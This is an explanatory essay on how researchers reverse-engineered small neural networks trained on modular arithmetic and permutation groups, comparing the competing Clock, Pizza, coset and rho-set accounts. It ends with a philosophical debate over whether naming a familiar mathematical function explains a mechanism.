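The Clock seems to require the network to multiply. In a standard transformer, the attention layer can help with this, because the amount of attention an input receives depends on the inputs themselves. To see what would happen if the network could not multiply this way, Zhong and colleagues trained a variant whose attention layer always mixes *a* and *b* in the same fixed proportions. It still learned modular addition, and its embeddings still formed circles.

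*The Clock and the Pizza* named the network's procedure the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge. The network represents *a* and *b* as points on the circle and takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so each possible answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. To find the answer, the network only has to work out which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

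In the example modulo 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is at (−0.56, −0.70). The pair 6 and 3 also adds up to 2, and its midpoint is at (−0.14, −0.17), on the same line but much closer to the centre. The pair 1 and 1 has its midpoint on the edge of the circle, on the opposite side of the centre. To treat opposite sides alike, the network needs something like an absolute value, which neurons can compute easily. One neuron outputs the positive part of a number, another outputs the positive part of its negative, and their sum is the absolute value.

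The distance from the centre affects the scores. In the Pizza, each candidate's score is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 5 + 4 the factor is 0.90, so the right answer beats its neighbours by 0.90 to 0.56. For 6 + 3 it is 0.22, and the right answer wins by only 0.22 to 0.14. The Clock would give 1.00 against 0.62 in both cases. On an ordinary 12-hour clock face, the Pizza fails completely for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

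The team used two main measures to tell the procedures apart. The first compared how the logits would respond to a tiny change in the embedding of *a* and to the same change in the embedding of *b*. The two responses should match in a Pizza but generally not in a Clock. Their average similarity was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for a standard one. The second measured how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference *a* − *b*, from 0 if it depends only on that difference to 1 if it does not depend on it at all. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the standard one scored 0.85.

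The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right when the team left it with a single circle, and 91.4% with three.

Much of the original evidence for the Clock algorithm would have looked the same in networks that use the Pizza algorithm, because both kinds of network have circular embeddings, a few strong frequencies and logits made of waves in *a* + *b* − *c*. Nanda and colleagues could not have tested for the difference directly, because nobody had described the Pizza algorithm yet.

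Nanda and colleagues' figures suggest that their network was not a pure Pizza. They found that the Clock's formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. In an exact Pizza, it could account for at most about 81%, because it ignores the extra factor. (The factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, and (2/π)² divided by 1/2 is about 0.81.)

### Were the Clock and the Pizza ever separate?

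*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks thought to use two different algorithms for modular addition, called Clock and Pizza, actually use the same one. The networks have slightly different attention layers, and if that difference did lead to different algorithms, people might have to reverse-engineer every network afresh.

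They build on an earlier 2025 paper by McCracken and several of the same authors. They say that paper found a single divide-and-conquer scheme in transformers and in simpler networks, resembling the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number's remainders can identify it. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. A prime such as 113 cannot be split up exactly in this way, but a network can do something similar with frequencies.

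In the table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives high scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives high scores to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2, the correct answer, gets a high score from both. Because each frequency rules out a large share of the candidates, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

On this account, Nanda and colleagues had described the first layer of neurons as more complicated than it was. Their formulas contained products of waves, whereas McCracken's team found that first-layer neurons were best described by the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*. This disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues apply the simpler formula to a neuron's total before negative values become zero, while Nanda and colleagues fitted the output afterwards. Setting the negative part of a sum of two waves to zero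 creates products of waves. The teams still seem to disagree about the attention layer, since Nanda and colleagues reported products in the output of two attention heads, before the neurons process it.

If each neuron starts from a sum of two waves, that sum has the form cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*), where training determines the shifts *φ* and *ψ*. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two arrangements of these shifts are possible. If every neuron has equal shifts for *a* and *b*, the neurons can respond only to the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc. If the shifts vary independently, the neurons keep all the information about both points, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The Clock, in which the first layer would already receive a single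 point on the edge of the circle, is not possible under these conditions.

To check which arrangement networks learn, they then downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation across a group of neurons sharing a frequency, and both plots were discs. Activity in both networks was strongest when *a* and *b* were close together, which is the dependence on *a* − *b* that was supposed to identify a Pizza. A torus appeared only in a simpler kind of network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of adding or mixing them.

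Results from hundreds of newly trained networks supported the same conclusion. The team compared where neurons were most active in each design, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Standard and fixed-attention transformers were about 0.02 apart, while each was about 0.10 to 0.12 from a network that only adds the two embeddings. The authors conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

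The evidence that the first layers are alike is strong, particularly because it includes the networks that Zhong and colleagues used to draw the distinction. The claim that the Clock does not occur is harder to assess, because the experiments all used modulus 59 and so did not include the network in which Nanda found the algorithm. The proof also assumes the simple form for neurons, which comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers.

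Even if their first layers are similar, the two published networks differed substantially on both of Zhong and colleagues' tests. Those differences could arise in how each network uses the disc afterwards. In networks with two or three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues often found circles after the first layer, so something like the Clock's single point on a circle can appear later in the calculation.

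Whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. In every account, the embeddings are waves at a few frequencies and the scores are highest when *c* equals *a* + *b*. The accounts differ on how the network computes the scores from the embeddings.

Nanda and colleagues also relied most on a textbook formula in that middle step. The angle-addition identity describes the neurons' combined output, and the matching coefficients are good evidence for that. But it now seems to explain poorly how individual neurons produce the output. This is a mild case of familiar mathematics making an explanation look more complete than it was, even though the person who proposed the explanation had not expected to find it.

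Researchers corrected the account while still using its original mathematical terms. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values in addition to sines and cosines, and the later papers add standard ideas from number theory and geometry.

### Multiplication, and a pattern hidden by the order of the numbers

Understanding a trained network can depend heavily on applying the right piece of known mathematics. Networks trained on modular multiplication looked disorderly until Nguyen labelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a generator (here 3) must be raised to produce that number.

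For example, modulo 7 with the generator 3, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The logarithm of 4 is therefore 4, and the logarithm of 5 is 5. To multiply 4 by 5, the method adds these logarithms to get 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The product is then the remainder of 3³ = 27, which is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 4 × 5 = 20 also leaves remainder 6.

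The same example shows how the usual order can hide a simple pattern. Suppose part of an embedding is positive for numbers with an even logarithm and negative for those with an odd one. The signs alternate when the numbers are sorted by logarithm, but in the usual order from 1 to 6 they run plus, plus, minus, plus, minus, minus, which looks irregular.

A standard result in number theory, about Gauss sums, shows that any single wave in the logarithms spreads equally over all the non-zero frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order. A network that used a few perfectly clean waves in the logarithms would therefore appear to use every frequency, which is what Nguyen says Furuta and colleagues reported. Their measurement and Nguyen's can both be right, but theirs does not show that the network had no simple structure.

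Nguyen measured how concentrated the embedding's energy was, from 0 (spread evenly over all frequencies) to 1 (packed into as few as possible). The embedding scored 0.07 in the usual order and 0.58 when ordered by logarithm, where the strong frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Follow-up experiments with ten primes from 59 to 113 all gave sparse patterns with four to seven main frequencies. With modulus 113, the pattern appeared for about 80% of the random starting points. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, which is too strong if the remaining networks did not show it.

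Nguyen had very little freedom in how to reorder the 112 numbers. This matters because someone who could put them in any order could probably make some network look tidier than it is. The structure of multiplication determines the logarithms except for the choice of generator, and there are only 48 generators modulo 113. Switching generators changes which frequencies are strong but not how many, so Nguyen could not have improved the result by trying them all.

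Nguyen establishes well that the network represents numbers by their logarithms, but gives weaker evidence that it uses a Clock rather than some other procedure based on logarithms. Nguyen reports sparse frequencies, neurons that each respond to one frequency, and striped patterns in the activity of some neurons. The stripes suggest that those neurons respond to the sum of the two logarithms. Nanda and colleagues treated periodic structure of this kind as suggestive, then tested it by removing and replacing parts of the network. Nguyen reports no such interventions, and none of the tests that Zhong and colleagues designed to distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. Nguyen acknowledges that other algorithms are possible.

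The discrete logarithm had also appeared in this field before. Nguyen notes that in 2024 Doshi and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights for modular multiplication that contained it, but did not connect it to the frequencies seen in trained networks. Permutations are harder to relabel because the order in which they are combined can change the result, and several teams have disagreed about networks trained on them.

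Exponentiation may be a better test of what researchers can find when they don't already know the answer. Nguyen has trained a two-layer transformer that computes *a* to the power *b* modulo 41 with perfect accuracy, but has not yet explained how it works. Taking logarithms turns this task into multiplication modulo 40. Taking them again would turn the multiplication into addition, but this doesn't work for all the numbers because 40 is not prime. For example, 5 × 8 is 0 modulo 40, which no sum of logarithms can represent.

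## Why did three teams explain the same group-composition networks differently?

Three teams reverse-engineered nearly identical networks trained to combine permutations, and each explained them differently, although all three knew the correct output for every possible input and drew on the same branch of textbook mathematics. Two of the teams published accounts that contradicted each other, and the third found structure that both had overlooked.

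### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations. Combining two permutations means doing one after the other, and the order matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives BCADE. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. Mathematicians write *ab* for doing *b* first and then *a*. The 120 permutations form a group called S₅, and its table of combinations has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

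A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The 24 permutations that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row doesn't move it either. This subgroup divides S₅ into five equal sets, called cosets, according to where the object in place 5 ends up. Sorting the permutations by which object ends up in place 5 gives a second family of cosets. Another subgroup contains the 60 even permutations, which an even number of swaps can produce. Its two cosets are the subgroup itself and the set of 60 odd permutations. S₅ has 156 subgroups.

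A representation assigns a matrix, or square table of numbers, to each permutation, so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The sign representation assigns the 1 × 1 matrix +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Another representation uses 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones that record where each object goes. These matrices never change a list of five equal numbers, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. The sign and standard representations are irreducible, which means they don't split into smaller ones. S₅ has seven irreducible representations. For modular addition, the corresponding representations are the rotations used in the Clock, one for each frequency.

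### An account based on multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply representation matrices. If ρ(*a*) is the matrix that a representation ρ assigns to *a*, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*). It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

tr[ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)].

Here *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's main diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, so the right answer scores 4 and a candidate that differs from it by a single swap scores 2.

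The team gave four lines of evidence, based mainly on one network with 128 neurons:

- **Logits.** The scores for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. No other representation contributed.
- **Embeddings.** The input embeddings lay almost entirely within the 17 dimensions, out of a possible 120, that belong to those two representations. So did 94% of the output weights.
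- **Neurons.** Seven neurons dealt only with the sign representation and 119 only with the standard one, while the other two never switched on. The team could recover the matrices ρ(*ab*) almost exactly from the neurons' activations.
- **Ablations.** Removing the part of the activations that matched ρ(*ab*) in the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Guessing at random would give about 4.79. Removing the parts that the account treated as noise did no harm.

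They repeated much of the analysis on seven groups and two architectures, with four random starting points for each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm.

Much of this came from the earlier work on modular addition. Chan and Nanda had co-written that paper, and Chughtai and colleagues say their lines of evidence mostly mirror those in it. They replaced waves with the entries of representation matrices, which made the Clock a special case of their algorithm. In the acknowledgements, they trace the project to a conversation with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who saw the connection between representations and S₅. They also credit Marks with the core idea of the algorithm. This suggests they had a candidate algorithm early on, whereas Nanda had not expected the one he found for modular addition.

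As in the Clock, the weakest step was the multiplication, because the neurons have only the ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. The team worked out how a few neurons can multiply two signs, but only hypothesized how multiplication might work for the standard representation. Only 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons matched ρ(*ab*). Most of the rest matched ρ(*a*) or ρ(*b*) separately, and 12.1% matched none of the three.

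### An account based on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up for permutations of five and six objects. They too noticed early on that the network's activations concentrated on particular representations. But when they plotted a neuron's values before the ReLU, they found only a few distinct values, and all the permutations that produced the same value belonged to one coset.

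Such a neuron can detect whether the combined permutation has a certain property, such as moving the object in place 5 to place 1. Permutation *b* moves that object to some place *i*, and permutation *a* moves whatever is in some place *j* to place 1, so the object reaches place 1 only if *i* and *j* are the same. In an example from the paper, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on *i*, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on *j*. The two numbers cancel exactly when *i* = *j*.

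If the neuron switches on, the object is certainly not in place 1, and the network can favour answers that put it elsewhere. The network also needs a neuron with the signs reversed, because the ReLU turns negative totals into zero. There are 25 questions of this kind, one for each combination of starting and final place, and their answers identify the permutation without the network having to multiply matrices.

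To see how common these neurons were, the team trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the permutations of six objects. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup for the one whose cosets fitted best, added up the variation within those cosets and divided the sum by the neuron's total variation. This ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and below a millionth for the vast majority of those.

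When the team removed the remaining neurons from the 128 S₅ networks, accuracy did not change in 126 of them and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This is a mild test, since it removes only about one neuron in a hundred. A stricter cut-off is more convincing, because it removed 24 of the 128 neurons from the median network and median accuracy stayed at 100%.

Stander and colleagues also altered the networks and checked whether the effects were what coset neurons should produce. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value had the most striking effect, reducing the average loss from 0.00000197 to about a five-millionth of that. This makes sense if all that matters is whether a neuron's total is zero, because the ReLU turns negative totals into zero and the absolute value doesn't. They argued that the matrix account did not predict this improvement.

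### Why most of the evidence fitted both accounts

The logits could not distinguish the matrix account from the coset account. In the standard representation, the trace score for a candidate *c* is one less than the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place. Each of these objects corresponds to a coset that *ab* and *c* share, so a network that only counted shared cosets would produce the logits that the matrix account predicts. Stander and colleagues prove that the same kind of correlation arises for other subgroups under certain conditions.

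The weights also fit both accounts. Any pattern that depends only on where a permutation sends the object in place 5, and so is constant on the corresponding cosets, is a constant plus a part in the standard representation. Coset neurons of this kind therefore look like standard-representation neurons to someone who measures representations. The ablations fit both accounts too, because removing the standard representation also removes what the coset neurons have computed.

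Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied representation matrices, apart from the ±1 of the sign representation. The earlier team had recovered the matrices from the activations, but both findings can be true. Each entry of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix is the answer to one of the 25 yes-or-no questions about where an object goes. If the neurons encode those answers, an analyst can add and subtract their activations to obtain the matrix, even if the network never multiplied any matrices.

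The coset account explained some things that the matrix account did not, such as the small number of distinct values. Neurons based on the same subgroup concentrated on one representation in some networks and on a different one in others, yet they behaved the same way. Someone who classified circuits by representation would have counted these as different mechanisms.

But the coset account also had a gap. Most subgroups involve several representations, so coset neurons could easily have mixed them, yet each neuron used only one. Stander and colleagues write in an appendix that they had no explanation for this pattern, on which Chughtai and colleagues had built their account. Chughtai and colleagues had likewise seen clusters that corresponded to cosets in a plot of the embeddings. They also put this in an appendix, and said it was hard to know whether the clusters meant anything because the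 plotting method is partly random.

### The structure both teams had missed

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) looked at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used. They found that the networks had learned small sets of vectors that the representation shuffles among themselves. They call such a set a ρ-set.

For example, if the corners of a tetrahedron are numbered from 1 to 4, every permutation of the numbers corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. The four arrows from its centre to its corners form a ρ-set, because each rotation or reflection only rearranges them. For the standard representation of S₅, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

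With the letters changed to match the formula above, the score that one ρ-set circuit gives to a candidate *c* is

−Σ **u**ᵀρ(*a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹)**v** × ReLU(**w**ᵀ**u** − **w**ᵀ**v**).

The sum runs over every pair of vectors **u** and **v** in the ρ-set, and **w** is a fixed vector that gives each of them a number. Each pair has its own neuron or neurons. If *c* is the right answer, *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹ is the identity and leaves **v** unchanged. The pairs that would lower the score most are then those in which **u** and **v** are the same vector, but they contribute nothing because their ReLU is zero. A wrong answer moves some **v** onto a different **u**, where the ReLU can be positive, and the score falls.

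For example, suppose the five vectors have length 1 and **w** gives them the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table compares the resulting scores with those from the trace formula.

| How the candidate differs from the right answer | Trace formula | ρ-set formula |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 4 | 5.00 |
| Swaps the vectors numbered 0 and 1 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Swaps the vectors numbered −2 and 2 | 2 | 0.00 |
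| Reverses the order of all five | 0 | −2.50 |

Both formulas give the right answer, but the trace formula assigns the same value to every single swap, unlike a single ρ-set circuit. This difference could account for some of the variation in the logits that the trace formula left unexplained.

The new account includes the main observation from each of the older ones. A ρ-set neuron uses only one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It is also constant on cosets, because all the permutations that move a vector to the same position have the same effect on the neuron. Wu and colleagues prove that a set of input weights with both properties must come from a ρ-set. The older accounts did not describe how a neuron's input and output weights are related, or how the neurons work together.

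The ρ-sets also accounted for a result that Chughtai and colleagues could not explain in 2023. They had expected networks to learn representations with fewer dimensions more often, but networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one that also had four. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The smallest one for the other representation has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 of the network's 128 neurons. Across all the representations of S₅, the order from most to least often learned matched the size of the smallest ρ-set, not the number of dimensions.

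### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested their account with compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to calculate a minimum for its accuracy without trying every input. The minimum holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the program that calculates it checks the explanation against the network's actual weights. A poor explanation only makes the minimum low.

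The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit in that network. If the ρ-set account is exact, this margin is the same for every pair of inputs, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once. It then calculates the most the real network's logits could differ from the idealised network's. Wherever the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must be right.

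The team trained 100 networks on S₅. Trying all 14,400 pairs took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed that the networks were essentially always right. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. Its guarantee was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. A program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many did not fit their account. In some, the vector **w** varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average guarantee for the remaining 55% was 91.7%. That figure fairly measures how well the account describes the networks it fits, but the team worked out why the others failed only after seeing their results, so the 50.4% better measures how much of the whole batch they understood.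 The account also did not match 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects or 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a low guarantee, such as the 0% for cosets, is not strong evidence against an explanation. The coset account leaves many details of the weights open, and the program assumed the worst case for all of them. They say some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The 0% does show that the coset account, as they translated it, was too incomplete to establish that the networks work. They report no separate figure for the matrix account, which treats the neurons' calculation as a black box.

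### The same tests on a network without cosets

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that had seemed to support the coset account, this time on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just 0, so these networks could not be using the coset algorithm. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

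| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of *a* and *b* | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

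The effects differ in size, partly because the networks modulo 53 trained for less time, but every change had an effect in the same direction. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value also reduced the loss in both, from 0.071 to 0.0045 in the networks modulo 53.

The ρ-set account explains why replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss of the permutation networks. The ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value. Across a complete ρ-set circuit, the contributions from the first term cancel, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the output. Doubling the logits of a network that already answers correctly makes it more confident and lowers its loss. This result had seemed to distinguish cosets from matrices, but explaining it requires neither a coset algorithm nor matrix multiplication.

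In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks add by a divide-and-conquer method that uses approximate cosets, even when the modulus is prime. Approximate cosets are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle after reordering to suit a neuron's frequency. If they are right, the networks that add modulo 53 and the permutation networks are more alike than Wu and colleagues supposed, and the matching results are less surprising.

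However, the looser definition excludes very little. Any neuron that follows a single wave is positive over one continuous stretch of the circle, and such a stretch counts as an approximate coset. Even if the broader theory is right, the interventions did not test the 2024 account's specific claim that the neurons used exact cosets of real subgroups.

### Later evidence for representations

Two papers from 2026 strengthen the case that representations are really in these networks and are not just a product of how researchers measure them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that under idealised training each neuron comes to use a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if the representation is complex). The result holds for any finite group and almost every random starting point.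 The paper also proves that the matrix describing a neuron's output weights becomes proportional to the product of the two matrices describing its input weights.

Wu and colleagues had already found this relation in trained networks. They guessed it by analogy with modular addition, then checked it against the weights. But the theorem covers networks that are trained on the whole table and whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Squaring makes exact multiplication easy, as Chughtai and colleagues had pointed out, so the proof does not show that the ReLU networks multiply matrices. The theorem also describes neurons one at a time, so it does not show whether they combine into complete ρ-set circuits.

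In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the group's multiplication table alone to predict, before training, which 16-dimensional part of the 120-dimensional embedding space a network would need. They found two equally good candidates for S₅, then trained 20 networks in the ordinary way. In the final embeddings, a median of 90.5% of the squared size was in the part belonging to the standard representation, compared with 13.3% by chance.

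When they confined the embeddings to this part from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. Networks confined to a random part of the same size could not learn even their training examples. This result is much stronger evidence than finding a representation after the fact, because the prediction could easily have failed. But it does not show which of the three explanations is right, since neurons that multiply matrices, compare cosets or use ρ-sets could all draw on the same 16 dimensions.

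All 20 networks learned the standard representation rather than the other candidate, and Jeong and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason is that a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for one representation and 100 for the other.

Researchers also disagree about how to describe the dispute. McCracken and colleagues write that the coset results refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm was universal. Jeong and colleagues write that the ρ-set account reconciled the two earlier descriptions. The patterns the teams observed are compatible, but the calculations they proposed are not, because multiplying matrices inside the neurons is a different procedure from the ρ-set formula.

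### Prior expectation or weak tests?

Wu and colleagues found both the representation pattern and the coset pattern in all the networks they examined, so textbook group theory had not led anyone to see patterns that were absent. The mistakes came in inferring what procedure would produce a pattern in the weights. Group theory has several procedures for combining permutations, and they share so many ingredients that evidence for one often looks like evidence for another, so the teams reached different explanations even though they shared a vocabulary.

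There is some circumstantial evidence that expectation influenced the matrix account. Chughtai and colleagues started from a successful analysis of modular addition, measured the new networks in terms of representations, and offered only a hypothesis for the one step that did not carry over. They also saw cosets and did not pursue them. But nobody recorded what the team expected before looking, and their caution about a partly random plot was reasonable at the time.

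Stander and colleagues are a partial counterexample, because their initial expectations did not stop them from finding something else. They built on the matrix account and used its tools for the first half of their investigation, but came to reject it. They then made a similar mistake, treating the drop in loss with an absolute value as evidence for cosets without checking whether a network without cosets would behave the same way.

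The evidence that the tests were weak is much more direct. The results from logits, weights and ablations were consistent with two incompatible procedures, and the interventions gave similar results in networks that could not be using exact cosets. Repeating the analysis on more networks did not help, because a test that cannot distinguish two explanations in one network usually cannot distinguish them in others. Knowing the right answer to all 14,400 questions did not help either, because every proposed procedure gave the same answers.

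Expecting a particular solution can also help researchers if they then test it rigorously. Wu and colleagues borrowed an idea from modular addition, as the 2023 team had, and one of them predicted that the vectors would form a ρ-set. They then had to turn their whole explanation, including the step inside the neurons, into a calculation. They could not get good guarantees for many of the 100 networks, which showed them that they did not fully understand those networks.

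## Does recognising familiar mathematics explain a network or reflect our vocabulary?

All three teams described the permutation networks in the language of group theory, which long predates neural networks. Neuroscientists and physicists also match unfamiliar things to mathematics they already know, and people in both fields have argued about how much this explains.

### Explaining a device by the function it computes

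The philosopher Frances Egan defends the practice. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, describes a kind of explanation common in neuroscience. A theorist proposes that part of the brain computes a particular mathematical function, then explains how computing it gives the animal an ability in its normal surroundings.

One of her examples is how people hold their eyes still between movements, which they can do for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. A network of cells in the brainstem receives brief signals about the velocity of each eye movement and keeps a running total of them, which gives the eye's current position. Mathematicians call this operation integration, so theorists describe the network as an integrator.

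Egan argues that the description helps because people understand integration independently of eyes and brains. It lets the theorist see a single pattern in what might have looked like a jumble of inputs and outputs, and predict how the network will respond to untested inputs. This kind of description is also very general, since a pocket calculator and a human brain can both add, although they almost certainly do it in different ways.

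On Egan's account, a device adds if its physical states can be matched to numbers in a way that respects cause and effect. Whenever the device enters the state matched to *n* and then the state matched to *m*, this must cause it to enter the state matched to *n* + *m*. In her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan calls these numbers the states' mathematical content. In a review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) compares this to measurement. A room at 20°C does not contain the number 20, which is supplied by the people measuring it. But the room does have a temperature, and temperatures really are related to one another in some of the ways that numbers are.

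For a trained network, this would mean that the mathematics belongs partly to the researcher and partly to the network. The researcher uses sines and cosines to label the network's states, but whether those states cause one another in the pattern the labels require is a fact about the network.

Neuroscientists have to discover that the brainstem network integrates, but the people who trained a network on addition modulo 113 chose the function themselves and would learn nothing from naming it. Egan's kind of explanation becomes informative when applied to the network's parts. Nobody trained the embedding to compute a cosine or the neurons to produce the cosine of a sum, so recognising those functions was a discovery about how the parts contribute to the whole.

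If an explanation works because people already understand the function, the same approach won't work for functions they don't understand. A network could compute a regular function that no mathematician has studied, and a researcher would have nothing to recognise.

Egan would probably accept only a weaker version of this. She agrees that theorists take their first hypotheses from a "toolbox" of familiar functions, and asks, "How else are theorists supposed to develop theories except by using what they know?" But they can revise those hypotheses, and her example is a 1980 model of how people parse sentences. Its designer started with a standard textbook parser and added to it to match what people can do with language, until the resulting function had no simple description apart from the task.

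Theorists can therefore end up with a function they did not already know. They then lose part of the benefit of using a familiar one, because nobody understands the revised function independently of the system it describes. They also need a function to start from, and it is easier to extend a parser that nearly works than to make sense of a network that resembles nothing in the textbooks.

### The objection that naming a function leaves the mechanism open

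Egan was writing against the new mechanists, philosophers who hold that a model explains a system only to the extent that it reveals the causes at work inside that system. David Kaplan, a new mechanist, requires the variables in a model to correspond to identifiable parts, activities or features of organisation in the real mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables to correspond to causal relations between the parts. On this view, a model that only specifies a function might describe behaviour accurately without explaining it, as Kepler's laws describe the planets' motion, or it might show how a system could work but not how it does.

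Egan replies that the planets do not compute Kepler's laws. Calling something an integrator is a claim about what produces its behaviour, and that claim could be false. She doubts there is a sharp line between models of how a system might work and models of how it does work, since a model can move from the first group to the second as evidence for it accumulates.

Egan also concedes that a complete account needs both the algorithm and the physical structures that carry it out, a point she repeats in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. But she denies that the variables must correspond to separate parts. In the eye-position network, every cell connects to every other, and only the state of the whole network stands for the position of the eye. Kaplan's rule would therefore exclude one of the better-understood models in neuroscience.

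This is a good defence of naming functions as a first step, but it is of limited use to people who reverse-engineer networks, because they share the mechanists' goal. The Clock and the Pizza compute the same function, for example, and researchers wanted to know which one a network used. Egan's example is still a useful warning that a network can carry out a clean mathematical operation without having a distinct part for each quantity, so failing to find such parts does not show that the operation is absent.

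*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) objects to Egan's position on different grounds, arguing that explanations in some areas of neuroscience also have to mention what a brain state represents in the outside world. This objection is weaker for a network that adds modulo 113, because its environment consists only of a table of sums.

### Is the mathematics true of the system or only of the model?

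The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff makes a more basic objection in *The Idealized Mind* (2025). He argues that Egan mistakes properties of the model for properties of the thing it models. His main example is David Marr's theory that the visual system finds edges by computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian, a function that smooths an image and measures how quickly its brightness changes. The function is exact, but nerve cells are noisy, so Kirchhoff concludes that the description is literally true only of the model.

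Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, answers that the description is approximately true of the visual system. Egan argues that laptops are noisy too, so if noise prevented a brain from computing, there would be no physical computers. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, accepts that such models may be approximately true but denies that this justifies believing in the computational states they describe.

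Researchers know every weight in a trained network, so they can make some progress on this dispute by measuring how far the idealised description is from the network itself. But showing that a description is "approximately true" is not enough if nobody has compared it with a rival. Zhong and colleagues found that the Clock's formula fitted a Pizza network fairly well.

However, some rival descriptions fit every possible measurement equally well. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Oron Shagrir gives the example of an electronic gate that responds to high and low voltages as follows.

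| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| High | High | High |

A gate that outputs a high voltage when at least one input is high computes OR if a high voltage means "true". If a low voltage means "true", it computes AND, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent in the surrounding machine determines which function the gate computes. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, responds that specifying how the gate behaves at each voltage leaves nothing undecided.

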